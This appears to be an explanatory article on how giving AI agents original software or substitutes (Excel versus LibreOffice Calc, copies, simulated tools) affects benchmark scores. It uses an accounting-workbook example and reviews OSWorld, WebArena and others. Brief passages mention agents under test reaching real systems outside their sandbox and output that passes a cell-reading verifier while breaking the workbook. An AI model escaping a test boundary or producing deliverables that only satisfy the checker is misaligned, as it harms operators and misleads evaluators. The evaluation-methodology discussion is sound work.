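# Original or substitute software for AI agents: how the choice affects evaluation and deployment

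## What a task assumes about its software, and what a score can show

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools or operating a computer. Companies and researchers test agents on work tasks, and the writer of a task usually has a particular program in mind, such as AutoCAD for modelling a product in 3D, Photoshop for retouching photographs or Excel for updating a budget. That program is the original software. Very often the agent gets a substitute instead, which may be a different program, a copy that the testers built, a simulation, or a code library that edits the files directly.

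The Remote Labor Index, for example, is a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built from 240 projects freelancers had already done for paying clients. Most of the projects are multimedia work, and some call for Photoshop or computer-aided design files. One test set-up used a desktop running Ubuntu, a version of Linux, which can't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360. Agents had to use GIMP and FreeCAD instead. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, counts these substitutes as less capable.

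Testers have practical reasons for such swaps, including licences and cost. But when the agent fails after a swap, readers can't tell from the score alone whether the fault lies with the model, the program, or the connection between the two.

### The parts of a run

An evaluation begins with a task, which consists of an instruction, some files and a rule for success. The evaluator sets up a starting state, usually a virtual computer with the files and a chosen set of programs. The harness, which is the software around the model, sends the model the instruction and a list of available actions. The model responds with an action, such as running a command or clicking a point on the screen. The harness carries out the action and returns the result as text or a screenshot, which the model uses to choose its next action. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or time runs out.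 The files the agent has produced by then are the deliverable, and a verifier (code, another model or a person) decides whether they pass.

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the record of everything the agent did and wrote, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation is in the database. Because a model's actions vary from run to run, evaluators repeat each task and call each repetition a trial. The guide adds that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating a model and a harness working together. The programs on the virtual computer are also part of what is being evaluated, although the headline usually gives only the model's name.

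Suppose a company's accountant keeps a workbook for the end of each month. One sheet holds the ledger entries. A pivot table, which groups and sums the rows of a longer table, compares actual costs with budget by department and has a calculated field for the variance. A macro (a small program inside the workbook, written in Microsoft's VBA language) imports the month's entries and refreshes the pivot table. The front page has a waterfall chart, which shows in steps how the budget figure became the actual one. The chart takes its numbers from cells that read from the pivot table. An agent's task is to update the workbook for September and return it ready for the finance director, who uses Excel, but the agent's computer has only Calc, the spreadsheet program in the free office suite LibreOffice.

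### Four places where the program enters

Calc will open an Excel input file, but LibreOffice's *About Converting Microsoft Office Documents* lists pivot tables, new chart types, conditional formatting and some formulas among the Excel features that may convert badly. The list is general, and later versions have made parts of it outdated, so each feature the accountant's workbook uses needs its own check.

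The pivot table mostly carries over to Calc, which has pivot tables too and, according to LibreOffice's guide, charts that draw on them. In the help for version 25.8, LibreOffice advises users to refresh a pivot table after importing it from Excel, a step that an agent could easily skip. Whether the calculated field is available depends on the version, because LibreOffice added that feature only in version 26.8, in August 2026. Users had asked for it since 2014, according to *Pivot Table Calculated Fields*, an announcement from Collabora, which developed the feature. Collabora claims that calculated fields are now preserved when a file is saved and reopened in Excel's formats, and that they give the same results in both programs. An agent using an earlier version of LibreOffice doesn't have the feature, and the task's author may never learn which version the test machine had.

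LibreOffice handles the waterfall chart worse. Releasebot's *LibreOffice Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the official notes for version 26.8, lists it among the newer Excel chart types that Calc can now import and export in a rudimentary way but cannot display or edit. The agent sees a message in place of the chart saying that LibreOffice does not yet support it. An ordinary column chart would have caused none of these problems. The substitute can therefore handle one workbook much better than another that looks equally demanding to an accountant.

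Besides opening the file, the task requires operations such as importing the entries, refreshing the pivot table and checking that the chart updates. The share of the needed operations that the supplied tools can perform is their coverage. Coverage is partial for the macro. LibreOffice's *Working with VBA Macros* describes the support for VBA as incomplete, though wide enough for most common uses, such as reading and writing cells and sheets. Only a trial run can show whether this macro stays within the supported part. Unless someone has ticked the "Executable code" box in the options, LibreOffice also turns the macro into comments, which the agent can read but not run. If the agent fails for this reason, the cause is a setting that a person using the same installation would also have run into.

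An able agent may get around the obstacle by importing the entries itself and refreshing the pivot table manually. That completes the macro's work for September, so the task covers more of the operations than it seemed to, and these matter more than the buttons. The agent has fewer options with the chart. Excel should redraw it from the updated cells when the director opens the file, if the links are intact. If the task also requires a new bar in the chart, the agent cannot add one in Calc.

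The agent then has to return the file in the format that the next person needs, and a substitute can damage the file without the agent noticing. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) reported that before version 26.8, LibreOffice damaged some of these newer charts when a user opened an Excel document, edited it and saved it back to Excel format. The agent would have seen no sign in Calc of the damage that the director would find. Macros carry a similar risk. According to *VBA Properties*, a help page for the older LibreOffice 6.4, changes made to the macro in LibreOffice are not saved when the file is saved in a non-LibreOffice format, and a separate option covers saving the original code again. An agent that repaired the macro could therefore hand over a workbook without the repair.

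Formulas can also give wrong results without warning. Excel's SUM function ignores TRUE values in the cells it adds up, whereas Calc counts each of them as 1. Suppose the agent, working in Calc, counts approved invoices by summing a column of TRUE and FALSE values and gets 40. The director will see 0 once Excel recalculates the formula.

Scoring is the last of the four places, because the verifier also uses software, and it is probably the one evaluators forget most often. If a script converts the finished workbook to an image with LibreOffice and a model judges the image, a good waterfall chart appears as an error message and the agent loses the point. If a person opens the file in Excel, the same chart passes. A script that only reads cell values will miss a ruined chart. Anthropic describes a similar problem in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. One task asked for a script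 without saying where to save it, but the tests looked in one particular location, so an agent could follow the instructions and still fail. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a frontier model passes none of many trials, the most likely cause is a broken task. The equivalent for the workbook would be a rubric that requires an edit to the waterfall chart on a machine where that edit is impossible.

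Benchmarks differ in how much these four places matter. Brand and Burnham compare the Remote Labor Index with two others, APEX-Agents and GDPval. APEX-Agents, by the company Mercor, has 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and about 90% of them end in a text answer. GDPval, by OpenAI, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations and mostly asks for files in Microsoft Office formats. A Photoshop file with its layers intact demands much more of the program that produced it than a text answer does. In the Remote Labor Index, part of that demand moves to the scoring, since human raters look at the output in a web viewer.

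### Which program, and through which interface

An agent's set-up involves choosing both a program to do the work and an interface through which the agent reaches that program. The interface can be the program's screen, typed commands, or a programming interface that lets code call the program's functions. People often describe a set-up by one feature, as in "it used the desktop" or "it had Python", which doesn't separate the two choices. For the month-end workbook, the combinations are as follows.

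| Program | Through the screen | Through commands or code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excel | Screenshots and mouse clicks on a Windows or Mac desktop | Scripts that steer a running copy of Excel |
| LibreOffice Calc | Screenshots and mouse clicks on a Linux desktop | A Python script that steers Calc over a local connection |
| No spreadsheet program | Not possible | A library such as openpyxl, which changes the cells in the file |

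The table's rows differ in coverage. In the bottom row, nothing recalculates until a spreadsheet program opens the file, so the agent cannot see whether its formulas give sensible results. The columns differ in the skills the agent needs. It must find a small menu entry in a screenshot and click it accurately when it works on the screen, but it must know the names of functions when it works in code. A model can be poor at one and good at the other with the same understanding of month-end accounts.

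The interface can also affect a score, even when the program underneath stays the same. APEX-Agents gives its agents 79 tools, many of which only wrap well-known Python libraries for Word and PowerPoint files. Brand and Burnham suspect that models would do better using the libraries directly, because they probably know them already, whereas they have to learn the wrappers' syntax during the task. They report no test of this. Still, "the agent had Excel" is an incomplete description, because it leaves out how the agent operated the program. An evaluator who replaces an agent's Linux desktop with Excel under script control changes both the software and the interface, so a higher score could be due to Excel or to the scripts.

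### Three questions that a score may answer

The right software depends on what the score is for. Here, S(model, software) is the share of trials that a model passes with a given set of programs and interfaces.

Someone who asks what the model can do with the professional's tools wants S(model, professional's software). For the workbook, that means a version of Excel with every feature the workbook uses, and an interface through which the model can reach those features. Most claims like "agents can now do an accountant's job" are about this score, since the accountant does that job in Excel. An evaluator can use a run in Calc to answer the question only after showing that replacing Excel with Calc makes no difference to this task, and the waterfall chart shows that it may make a difference.

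A different reader, such as a forecaster or a safety team, wants to know what the model can do at its best. The safety team may need to know whether the model could carry out a dangerous task if a determined user equipped it well. The relevant quantity is the maximum of S(model, software) over all the software one could supply, and elicitation is the effort to get near that maximum. Excel has no special status here, and the best set-up may use Python for the sums, LibreOffice for the pivot table and Excel for a last look. Since no evaluator can try everything, the best score found is a lower bound on what the model could do, apart from chance variation between trials. Brand and Burnham think that scores on some of the benchmarks they review are well below the maximum. They expect that harnesses built purely around writing code would do better on APEX-Agents, and they don't consider any of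 the Remote Labor Index's set-ups a particularly good fit for its output files.

A finance department that is about to buy a product has the narrower question of how the product will perform in that department. The test should therefore use the software the product will work with there, in the same version and with the same settings and permissions, whether or not it is the original software. If the company runs LibreOffice, the test should run in LibreOffice, and a good result in Excel would mislead the buyer. OpenAI came close to addressing this kind of question when it tested Claude models for GDPval through the ordinary claude.ai website. Brand and Burnham find the choice reasonable for that reason, but note that another harness might have got better results from the same models.

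*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, by Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, argues from the buyer's perspective. It counts a task as realistic only if its context, tools, required output and constraints match those of the real work. The team examined 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks with a language model's help, using experts to validate the method, and found no single benchmark that met all their criteria for use in public administration. The criteria also include cost and fairness, so the finding covers much more than software. Still, a ministry that relies on published scores is nearly always relying on results from tools other than its own.

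The purpose of an evaluation also affects how repeated trials should be scored. To measure a model at its best, the relevant figure may be how often it succeeds at least once in several attempts. A finance department that closes its books every month needs every attempt to work, which means three successes in a row each quarter. Anthropic calculates that an agent that passes 75% of single trials passes three in a row only about 42% of the time.

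### Why tool access is a confound

A confound is a factor that changes together with the one under study, so that nobody can tell their effects apart. Suppose last year's model passed 20% of a set of workbook tasks in Calc, and this year's model passes 50% of them in Excel. The gain of 30 points splits as follows:

S(new, Excel) − S(old, Calc) = [S(new, Calc) − S(old, Calc)] + [S(new, Excel) − S(new, Calc)]

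The first bracket compares two models on the same program, and the second compares two programs with the same model. Both contain S(new, Calc), which no one measured. If it were 45%, the better model would account for 25 of the 30 points. If it were 22%, the model would account for 2 and Excel for the other 28. Even if that score were known, the split would not be unique. It could also be calculated using the old model's score in Excel, which would give different shares whenever the new model gains more from Excel than the old one did.

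Comparisons between companies' models have the same weakness. In GDPval, OpenAI's own models worked with web search and a code tool that had various libraries installed, Claude models worked through their website, and OpenAI gave no details for Gemini or Grok, so differences between those scores may reflect the tools as well as the models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a version of GDPval with one harness for all models, which removes that confound, though a single harness may suit some models better than others. Tools can also produce some of the scored work themselves. In one set-up for the Remote Labor Index, agents made their videos with Google's Veo 3 Preview, a separate video generator that renders text inaccurately, so a garbled caption in an agent's video may have been Veo's work.

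*The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) draws on work at Google to describe how developers run a standard benchmark, see the composite score move by a few points, and have no idea why. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* relates a case from an Anthropic engineer in which a newer model seemed to do better on tasks that involved database queries. The model had started capping the number of rows that a query returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once the engineer repaired the harness, much of the improvement disappeared. The account is second-hand, from a company that sells evaluation software, but it is plausible that a change in the model also changed its exposure to a fault in the tools. Measuring the size of such effects properly requires experiments that vary the tools on purpose.

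### When a comparison with people is fair

Many agent scores are implicit comparisons with a professional, and psychologists have long experience of comparing unlike minds. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows from linguistics and developmental psychology the distinction between what a system knows (its competence) and what it does in a particular test (its performance). Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, as if surprised. They knew something about gravity that their clumsiness had hidden. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* reports that Hu and Frank found a comparable effect in language models, where demands incidental to a task can mask what a model is able to do. An unfamiliar menu in Calc can mask an agent's ability in the same way.

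Firestone writes about image recognition, not office work, but his three remedies carry over quite well. One remedy is to put human limits on the machine. Researchers placed a model of the human retina in front of image-recognition networks, and the altered pictures that still fooled the networks then tended to fool people as well. For the workbook, this would mean testing an agent that works in Excel through the screen, as the accountant does. Another is to put the machine's limits on people. Volunteers who had to describe strange noise images using only the labels available to the network agreed with it more often than chance would predict. For the workbook, the accountant would do the September update in Calc, with the same settings and time limit as the agent. If she cannot edit the waterfall chart either, the agent's failure to do so is no evidence of how the two compare. This test is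 cheap, and evaluators could run it far more often.

The third remedy is to give each side the version of the task that suits it and compare the results. The accountant gets Excel, the agent gets Python or whatever else it handles best, and the same director judges both workbooks. None of the three remedies is perfect. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends that designers of such studies plan for the differences between people and algorithms, including that people cannot set aside what they already know. For example, the accountant's ten years of Excel experience will help her with some parts of Calc and hinder her with others.

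A fair test may also confirm a difference. Psychologists who suspected that chimpanzees lacked only the vocal tract for speech taught one sign language, but he never acquired its grammar. Firestone's example for machines is a set of nine image-recognition networks that performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task that people find trivial. Some concluded that networks without feedback connections cannot learn such relations, but Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) have since reported, in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks. Failure in Calc, Excel and Python is much better evidence that an agent lacks an ability than failure in Calc alone, but someone may still find a set-up in which the agent succeeds.

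One objection is that an agent need not work as people do, because the client pays for a correct workbook and has no stake in how it was made. Insisting on Excel and a mouse may handicap a system that could do the sums in Python in a few seconds. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* finds a related bias in criticism of machine learning, where critics score the machine against an inflated picture of human competence. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this bias "anthropofabulation". Accountants also forget to refresh pivot tables, so a fair baseline is the work they actually hand in.

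The objection is right about the agent's methods, and anyone who wants to know the best a model can do should accept it in full. It has less force for the deliverable. An agent could compute September's totals in Python and paste them over the pivot table as plain numbers. Every figure would be correct, and a verifier that reads cell values would pass the file. But when the accountant ran her macro in October, nothing would update. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the client needed a September report or a workbook that keeps working. The task's author has to decide which before choosing the software for the agent or the verifier.

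## Choosing between the original program and a substitute

An evaluator could give the agent the month-end workbook with Excel, Calc, a spreadsheet program written for the test, a few functions that imitate an accounting system, a language model that simulates one, or a Python library and no spreadsheet program. These options run roughly from most to least like what the accountant works with. The less similar options usually make the test easier to share and repeat.

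### From the original to no program at all

With Excel itself, the agent has every feature the workbook needs, and it produces the finished file in the same program the director will use to open it. The evaluator should fix the version, because an update between two runs changes the test. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) presents Deskif-Bench, a benchmark for studying how agents' results change from one release of a desktop program to the next. The benchmark covers six programs, including Blender and FreeCAD, with at least 30 tasks each, and a script checks the file the agent saved. A fixed version leaves out only the vendor's later changes, which matter mainly to a buyer whose office installs every update. Using the original program requires a licence and a machine that can run it, and resets are sometimes slow.

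An evaluator can't keep an online service at one version, because the vendor can change it at any time. *WebForge* (2026) cites a project that sampled tasks from Mind2Web, a collection covering 137 websites, and found that 12% of the sampled tasks had expired within a year.

The next option is another program with the same function. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark set in an imaginary software firm, which uses GitLab where a real one might use GitHub, ownCloud for Google Drive or Microsoft Office, Plane for Jira and RocketChat for Slack. The agent still has to use a full program, with menus and defects that nobody designed for a test. But the evaluation misses whatever is unique to the original, and how much that matters depends on the task. Sending a message is much the same in RocketChat as in Slack, but ownCloud, which the firm uses mainly to store, share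 and jointly edit files, can't replace Excel for a task that needs pivot tables. Such substitutes are usually free, and evaluators can pass on copies. A program that is a substitute in one task can also be the original in another, as GitLab would be for a team that keeps its code there.

Where no suitable program exists, evaluators write one. *WAREX* (2025) describes REAL, a benchmark with replicas of Amazon, Uber and LinkedIn under the names Omnizon, Udriver and NetworkIn. For *OS-Omni* (2026), Shen, Hsieh and colleagues wrote 18 programs, including a bank, a ride-hailing service, an image editor and a spreadsheet, and 180 of their 300 tasks use them. The builders of a copy control every record in it, so a verifier can look up the result in the database. However, the copy includes only what they thought of. *WebForge* argues that controlled sites make agents look more robust than they are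 because they have no pop-ups, cookie dialogs or network delays. A copy could also make an agent look worse than it is, if the agent fails on a clumsy menu that the real vendor would have fixed.

Some copies replace programs that anyone can download for free. OS-Omni has OpenBlender, a browser program for editing 3D scenes, whereas Deskif-Bench uses Blender itself. Shen and colleagues give the practical reason that operating systems support specialised programs unevenly, while browser versions provide a consistent interface for evaluation. However, a score in OpenBlender is weak evidence of how well an agent would do in Blender until someone has compared the two. Copies are also becoming easier to make. *WebAnything* (2026) describes a method for building local environments that correspond to specified websites, and mentions a related project, WebArena-Infinity, that alternates between generating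 a site and testing it.

A tool simulated by code is smaller than a copy of the original program. The evaluator writes a function, say `post_entry(account, amount)`, that adds a row to a table and returns "entry posted", with no accounting system behind it. The agent sees the same name, inputs and reply as it would with the real tool. The function takes about an hour to write, runs almost instantly and gives the same answer every time, but it covers only the cases its author foresaw. If the real system rejects entries for a closed month and the function accepts them, an agent that posts September's costs to August will pass the test but have the entry rejected in deployment.

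A language model can stand in for the tool instead. It receives a description of the tool and a record of the calls so far, and writes the reply the tool would plausibly give. Nobody has to foresee each case, so an evaluator can offer an agent hundreds of tools without programming any of them, though every call costs money. Because the model has no actual ledger to read from, it may report a balance that contradicts the entries it accepted ten calls earlier, or answer differently in the next trial. Only tests against the real tool can show how often this happens.

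Benchmarks already use language models to play people. In TheAgentCompany, Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the colleagues whom the agent can message. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) includes a simulated user that answers only from a fixed set of facts and was validated separately. Both precautions would make sense for simulated tools too.

The last option is to give the agent a file-editing library and no program. This least resembles what the accountant sees on her screen, but the output may be closer to the file she has to deliver than a copy's would be, because openpyxl writes a real Excel file. The library is free and runs on almost any machine. However, it doesn't recalculate formulas or show the agent the page, and it doesn't support some features. The verifiers in *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks on a desktop computer, check most office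 files with openpyxl and similar libraries for Word and PowerPoint, but they have to read the raw file format for properties that the libraries don't support.

### The grounds for using a substitute

**Licences.** Xie and colleagues built the main part of OSWorld on Ubuntu, although figures they quote show Windows on 69.5% of desktop computers in 2023 and Linux on only 3.1%. They saw potential copyright problems in using closed-source systems. They rejected ChromeOS because it depends on a Google account, and macOS because, in their view, installing it on machines not made by Apple is in theory illegal. They also wanted open-source programs with a suitable licence, but Epoch AI points out in a review of the benchmark that two of the eight main programs they chose, Chrome and VS Code, are not open source.

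They mainly wanted a benchmark for public use, but they also wrote 43 Windows tasks around Excel, Word and PowerPoint, which a team can run in-house or with a purchased licence. Licensing also kept Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues (2024) from supplying a ready-made copy of Windows 11 with *Windows Agent Arena*, although most of them worked at Microsoft. Each user instead downloads a trial version from Microsoft and runs a script that prepares it. OS-Omni users still have to activate Windows themselves and need Apple hardware for the macOS and iOS tasks.

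These are researchers' readings of the licences. An evaluator needs to check the vendor's own terms for the exact product and edition, including any limits on virtual machines, such as how many copies may run and on whose hardware. The evaluator should also check whether the terms allow automated use, since a licence for a named employee may not cover an agent that runs overnight. If the results will be public, the evaluator should find out whether the vendor restricts publishing benchmark results. A company that privately tests an agent on software it already has doesn't need the right to redistribute that software, so this argument for substitutes is much weaker there than for a public benchmark.

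**Identical resets.** Agents change files, accounts and settings, so every trial has to start from the same state. Evaluators can't restore a live website that someone else runs. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of web tasks, avoids live websites partly because CAPTCHAs (puzzles that keep out automated visitors) and changes in content and configuration make it hard to compare systems fairly over time. It supplies its own sites in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, along with scripts that restore the starting state.

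This argument is weaker for installed programs, because an evaluator can save and restore a virtual machine with Excel on it just as well as one with Calc. Shen and colleagues do this for Windows and macOS as well as Linux. Speed can still be a problem. *MacAgentBench* (2026) reports that its macOS machines start in 30 seconds, while those of an earlier benchmark, macOSWorld, run on dedicated Mac hardware in Amazon's cloud and need 15 minutes for each reset. If MacAgentBench's 676 tasks were run one after another, the waiting would total less than 6 hours on its own machines and 169 hours on macOSWorld's. The operating system is the same in both, and MacAgentBench saves time by letting all its machines share one base image and store only their own changes.

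**Parallel runs.** Bonatti and colleagues estimate that many benchmark tasks take 10 to 20 steps, at 10 to 30 seconds a step. At 15 steps of 20 seconds each, their 154 tasks would take almost 13 hours in sequence. Running them in parallel on machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud takes as little as 20 minutes. Those machines run real Windows 11, so a closed operating system needn't prevent parallel runs. But a vendor may charge for each copy of a program. AutoCAD licences for forty machines could then cost forty times as much as for one, while FreeCAD would still be free.

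Licence fees are only part of the cost, because someone also has to write the verifier. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different evaluation functions. They say they chose open-source programs partly because these are easier to access when setting up and checking tasks. Even so, they needed a decryption tool to read Thunderbird's account data and had to write an extension to get information out of VS Code. A copy built for the test is easier to check, but programmers have to build and maintain it. For a single afternoon's trial of the month-end workbook, an Excel licence is almost certainly cheaper than building a copy.

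**An agent's mistakes in a substitute don't affect real systems.** If an agent pays the wrong invoice in OS-Omni's imitation bank, nobody loses money. With live tools, such mistakes can do real harm. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed cases in which agents under test had reached real systems, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on such cases in August.

These cases suggest that the boundary around the test matters more than which program runs inside it. Calc on a machine with an open internet connection is no safer than Excel on the same machine, and OSWorld's virtual machines do have internet access. A browser, a mail account or a tool for installing packages can each give an agent a way out of the test. Telling an agent to stay inside the test won't stop it from leaving if it misunderstands where the test ends.

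Many original programs can still run in isolation. The accountant's task needs an installed copy of Excel and a workbook with invented figures, but no password that works anywhere else. The evaluator can activate the program, save the virtual machine and then disconnect it from the network before the agent starts. If the program has to contact its vendor periodically, the evaluator can allow the vendor's address and block all others. The model can run outside the virtual machine, as long as the harness passes on only the model's actions and their results.

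Evaluators can't run their own copy of a program that exists only on the vendor's servers, such as Google Sheets. They need either a separate test environment provided by the vendor or a substitute. When a mistake could move real money or send mail to real customers, a disconnected substitute is the better choice, even if it resembles the original less closely.

### What four well-known benchmarks chose

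WebArena mixes original software with substitutes. Zhou and colleagues chose a shop, a forum, a site for collaborative software development and a content management system after reviewing about 200 examples from their own browser histories. They built all four on open-source code and filled them with data sampled from real sites. The development site is based on the actual GitLab project, while the shop, OneStopShop, stands in for sites such as Amazon and eBay. In 2023 the best agent tested, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the 812 tasks, and people completed 78.24%.

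In 2024, OSWorld tested agents in Chrome, Thunderbird, the media player VLC, VS Code, GIMP and three LibreOffice programs. It used LibreOffice 7.3.7.2, which came with Ubuntu 22.04 and was released before LibreOffice added the calculated fields that the accountant's pivot table needs. The best agent at the time passed 12.24% of the tasks, while people passed 72.36%.

The Office results in Microsoft's *Windows Agent Arena*, from the same year, are easy to mistake for results about Microsoft Office. The agents work in real Windows 11 and use Microsoft's Edge browser and File Explorer, but they edit documents and spreadsheets in LibreOffice Writer and Calc, probably because Bonatti and colleagues adapted about two thirds of the tasks from OSWorld. According to the benchmark's announcement, most Office tasks fail. The best agent overall passed none of them, while people passed 75.8%.

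Xu and colleagues wanted TheAgentCompany to be fully self-hosted, unlike benchmarks that depend on a third party's platform. They considered a desktop with office software but kept to web programs because businesses are moving to them. This choice also determined the interface. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the 175 tasks.

These scores are now out of date. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld from July 2025. The successor benchmark has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and the same model completed only 20.6% of them. The new tasks rely much more on copies. XLANG Lab hosts 31 websites of its own, including mail, banking and team chat, because live sites can change their layouts, block automated visitors and depend on account histories that no one can reproduce.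 Because the lab controls the sites, it can also send the agent a new message in the middle of a task.

Other successors kept or changed the software to suit what they were testing. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) tests agents with a large set of tools, so it reuses TheAgentCompany's four services, which offer far more possible actions than other benchmarks. *WindowsWorld* (2026) runs a fixed set of common office programs in Windows virtual machines and lets agents use only the screen. OS-Omni covers desktops, phones and the web, and its best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, averages 68.5%, compared with 77.3% for people. Some recent benchmarks have not moved towards substitutes. Agents' Last Exam requires tasks to use the experts' own software, and CADWorld and ProSoftArena deal with professional programs.

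### Does OSWorld's open-source software matter?

Epoch AI reviewed 361 of OSWorld's tasks, leaving out eight that need Google accounts, and concluded that the reliance on Linux and open-source programs is "probably not a major issue". The reviewers acknowledge that most people use Windows and Microsoft Office, where the exact steps differ. But they expect that any error would make OSWorld scores understate what models can do in popular software, because developers may train their models mainly on that software. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who found that training on data from two operating systems gives better results on one of them than training on data from that system alone. The reviewers suspect that the large developers train on data from every system available.

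The review also covers how much the tasks depend on the programs. One reviewer sorted every task, and the other checked a random sample. They found that an agent can complete about 15% of the tasks with only a terminal, the window for typed commands. In about another 30%, it can replace much of the on-screen work with commands and Python scripts. One such task is to fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. The agent has to find out which file is open, but a few lines of Python can do the rest. Epoch AI saw agents install the Python library openpyxl for such tasks even when their harness had no separate tool for running code.

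These figures partly support the judgement, because if an agent fills the cells with Python, it makes little difference whether Calc or Excel is on the screen. But they also mean that a high score is limited evidence that an agent can use Calc's menus, let alone Excel's, since it might pass many spreadsheet tasks without having learned them.

The experiment by Wang and colleagues is also only partly reassuring, because skills did not fully carry over between systems. As Epoch AI acknowledges, training on one system alone gave worse results on a second system than training on the second directly. How far this gap has closed depends on what the developers trained on, which the reviewers are guessing.

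Xie and colleagues moved some OSWorld tasks from Ubuntu to Windows and compared the results. GPT-4V, working from screenshots alone, passed 4.88% of the tasks on Ubuntu and 2.55% on Windows, and the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.7. They concluded that findings from OSWorld transfer to Windows with high reliability. That seems too strong, because the success rate fell by almost half. The correlation doesn't reflect this drop, since halving every Windows result would leave it unchanged. A correlation of 0.7 also means that results on one system account for only about half of the variation on the other (0.7² = 0.49). And if the test used OSWorld's 43 Windows tasks, 2.55% is about one task.

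In the more recent OS-Omni, all three frontier models that Shen and colleagues tested did better than people on Linux, but the best model scores were 54.2% on macOS and 41.7% on iOS. People scored about 80% and 75% on those systems, so the tasks weren't unusually hard for humans. The operating system may not account for the whole difference, because the tasks differ between platforms and touch controls may explain part of the gap on phones. Still, Epoch AI expected Linux scores to lag behind ability on more popular systems, and for macOS the opposite happened. One possible reason is that Linux machines are the easiest to copy and reset, which makes them convenient for training agents as well as testing them.

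Another objection is that using Calc limits which tasks the benchmark can include. Xie and colleagues took some of the material for their Calc tasks from Excel forums, and the instruction for one task mentions "the opened Excel", although the main set runs on Ubuntu machines without Excel. Apart from a few deliberately impossible tasks, a question about Excel could enter the main set only in a form that makes sense in Calc. The accountant's request for a new bar in her waterfall chart could not have become an ordinary task there. The main set therefore tests only features that the two programs share, and even a perfect score would leave the rest of Excel untested.

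Epoch AI's judgement is reasonable for the short, routine tasks in OSWorld, and Epoch AI itself says in its summary that a high score reflects only the ability to do simple tasks in Linux with popular open-source programs. The judgement does not justify replacing Excel with Calc when a task's files or instructions depend on Excel.

### Matching the software to the question

An evaluation may need to measure what a model can do with the professional's tools, what it can do at its best, or how a product will perform in a particular workplace. Public benchmarks, however, mostly serve to compare models under equal conditions. Substitutes are most useful for this comparison because every team can run the same software, but the ranking holds only for that software.

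| Software supplied | Ability with the professional's tools | Ability at its best | Performance in a particular workplace | Comparison of models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, fixed version | First choice | One of the set-ups to try | First choice if the workplace uses that version | Good if all testers can get licences |
| Another program with the same function | Only after a comparison with the original on the same tasks | Worth trying, especially if it is easier to script | First choice if the workplace uses it | Good, and easy to repeat |
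| Copy built for the test | Only for functions that someone has checked against the original | Weak, because missing functions may hold the model back | Useful for rehearsing risky actions | Good where live services change or block agents |
| Tool simulated by code | Weak, but shows whether the agent makes the right calls | Weak, for the same reason as a copy | Useful before the real tool is ready | Good for narrow tasks |
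| Tool simulated by a language model | Unsuitable without checks against the real tool | Unsuitable, because wrong replies can raise or lower the score | Useful only for finding problems early | Needs many trials, because replies vary |
| File-editing library, no program | Only if the finished file is all that counts and someone checks it in the original | Often strong for spreadsheets and documents | First choice if the product will work this way | Good for features the library covers |

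## Testing how closely a substitute matches the original

Fidelity is how closely a substitute's responses and changes of state match those of the original. An evaluator might test how well an agent posts ledger entries in a simulated accounting system, so that mistakes can't affect the real one. The score is useful to a firm only if the simulation behaves like the system the firm uses. Fidelity is separate from coverage, because a substitute can offer every function a task needs and still get some of them wrong.

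### Comparing one call at a time

A fidelity test begins by recording how the original software behaves. The evaluator sets up a test company in the real accounting system and makes calls such as `post_entry("travel", 400)`, saving each call with its response and the state of the ledger before and after. Some calls should fail, because agents make mistakes and the substitute has to reject whatever the original rejects.

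The evaluator then sets the substitute to the state the ledger was in before a recorded call, with the same accounts, entries and closed months. Otherwise, the substitute might reject the call only because an account is missing, even if its logic is correct. The evaluator sends the same call, compares the response, any error and the resulting state with the recording, and then moves on to the next one.

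Testers need to compare the state separately because a substitute can return the correct response and still end in the wrong state. For example, the real system might post the entry and add a line to an audit log, while the substitute returns "entry posted" but leaves the log empty. The agent would not notice the difference until it looked at the log.

An exact match is too strict a test, because two systems will give the same entry different reference numbers and times. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which concerns language models that simulate an agent's surroundings, includes a rubric for grading simulated responses against real ones. Under this rubric, live figures may vary within reason, but verifiable facts should match. The rubric also covers empty results and "not found" errors. *Firefly* (2026) points out that weather and stock tools give different answers to the same call over time,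 and that fortune-telling tools answer at random. It is therefore worth sending some calls to the original twice, because even a perfect substitute's answers should be expected to differ from the original's as often as the original's own answers differ between repeated calls.

The same procedure works for a desktop program. A script can open the month-end workbook in Excel and in Calc, refresh the pivot table in each and save the two files. The evaluator then compares the cell values and opens both files in Excel to see whether they look the same.

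### How MCP-Persona tested its copy of Lark

*MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely its simulated applications match the originals for part of its benchmark. The benchmark's agents use personal applications such as Slack, Instagram and Lark (a workplace application with chat and calendars) through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools. The team simulated these applications because they depend on personal accounts.

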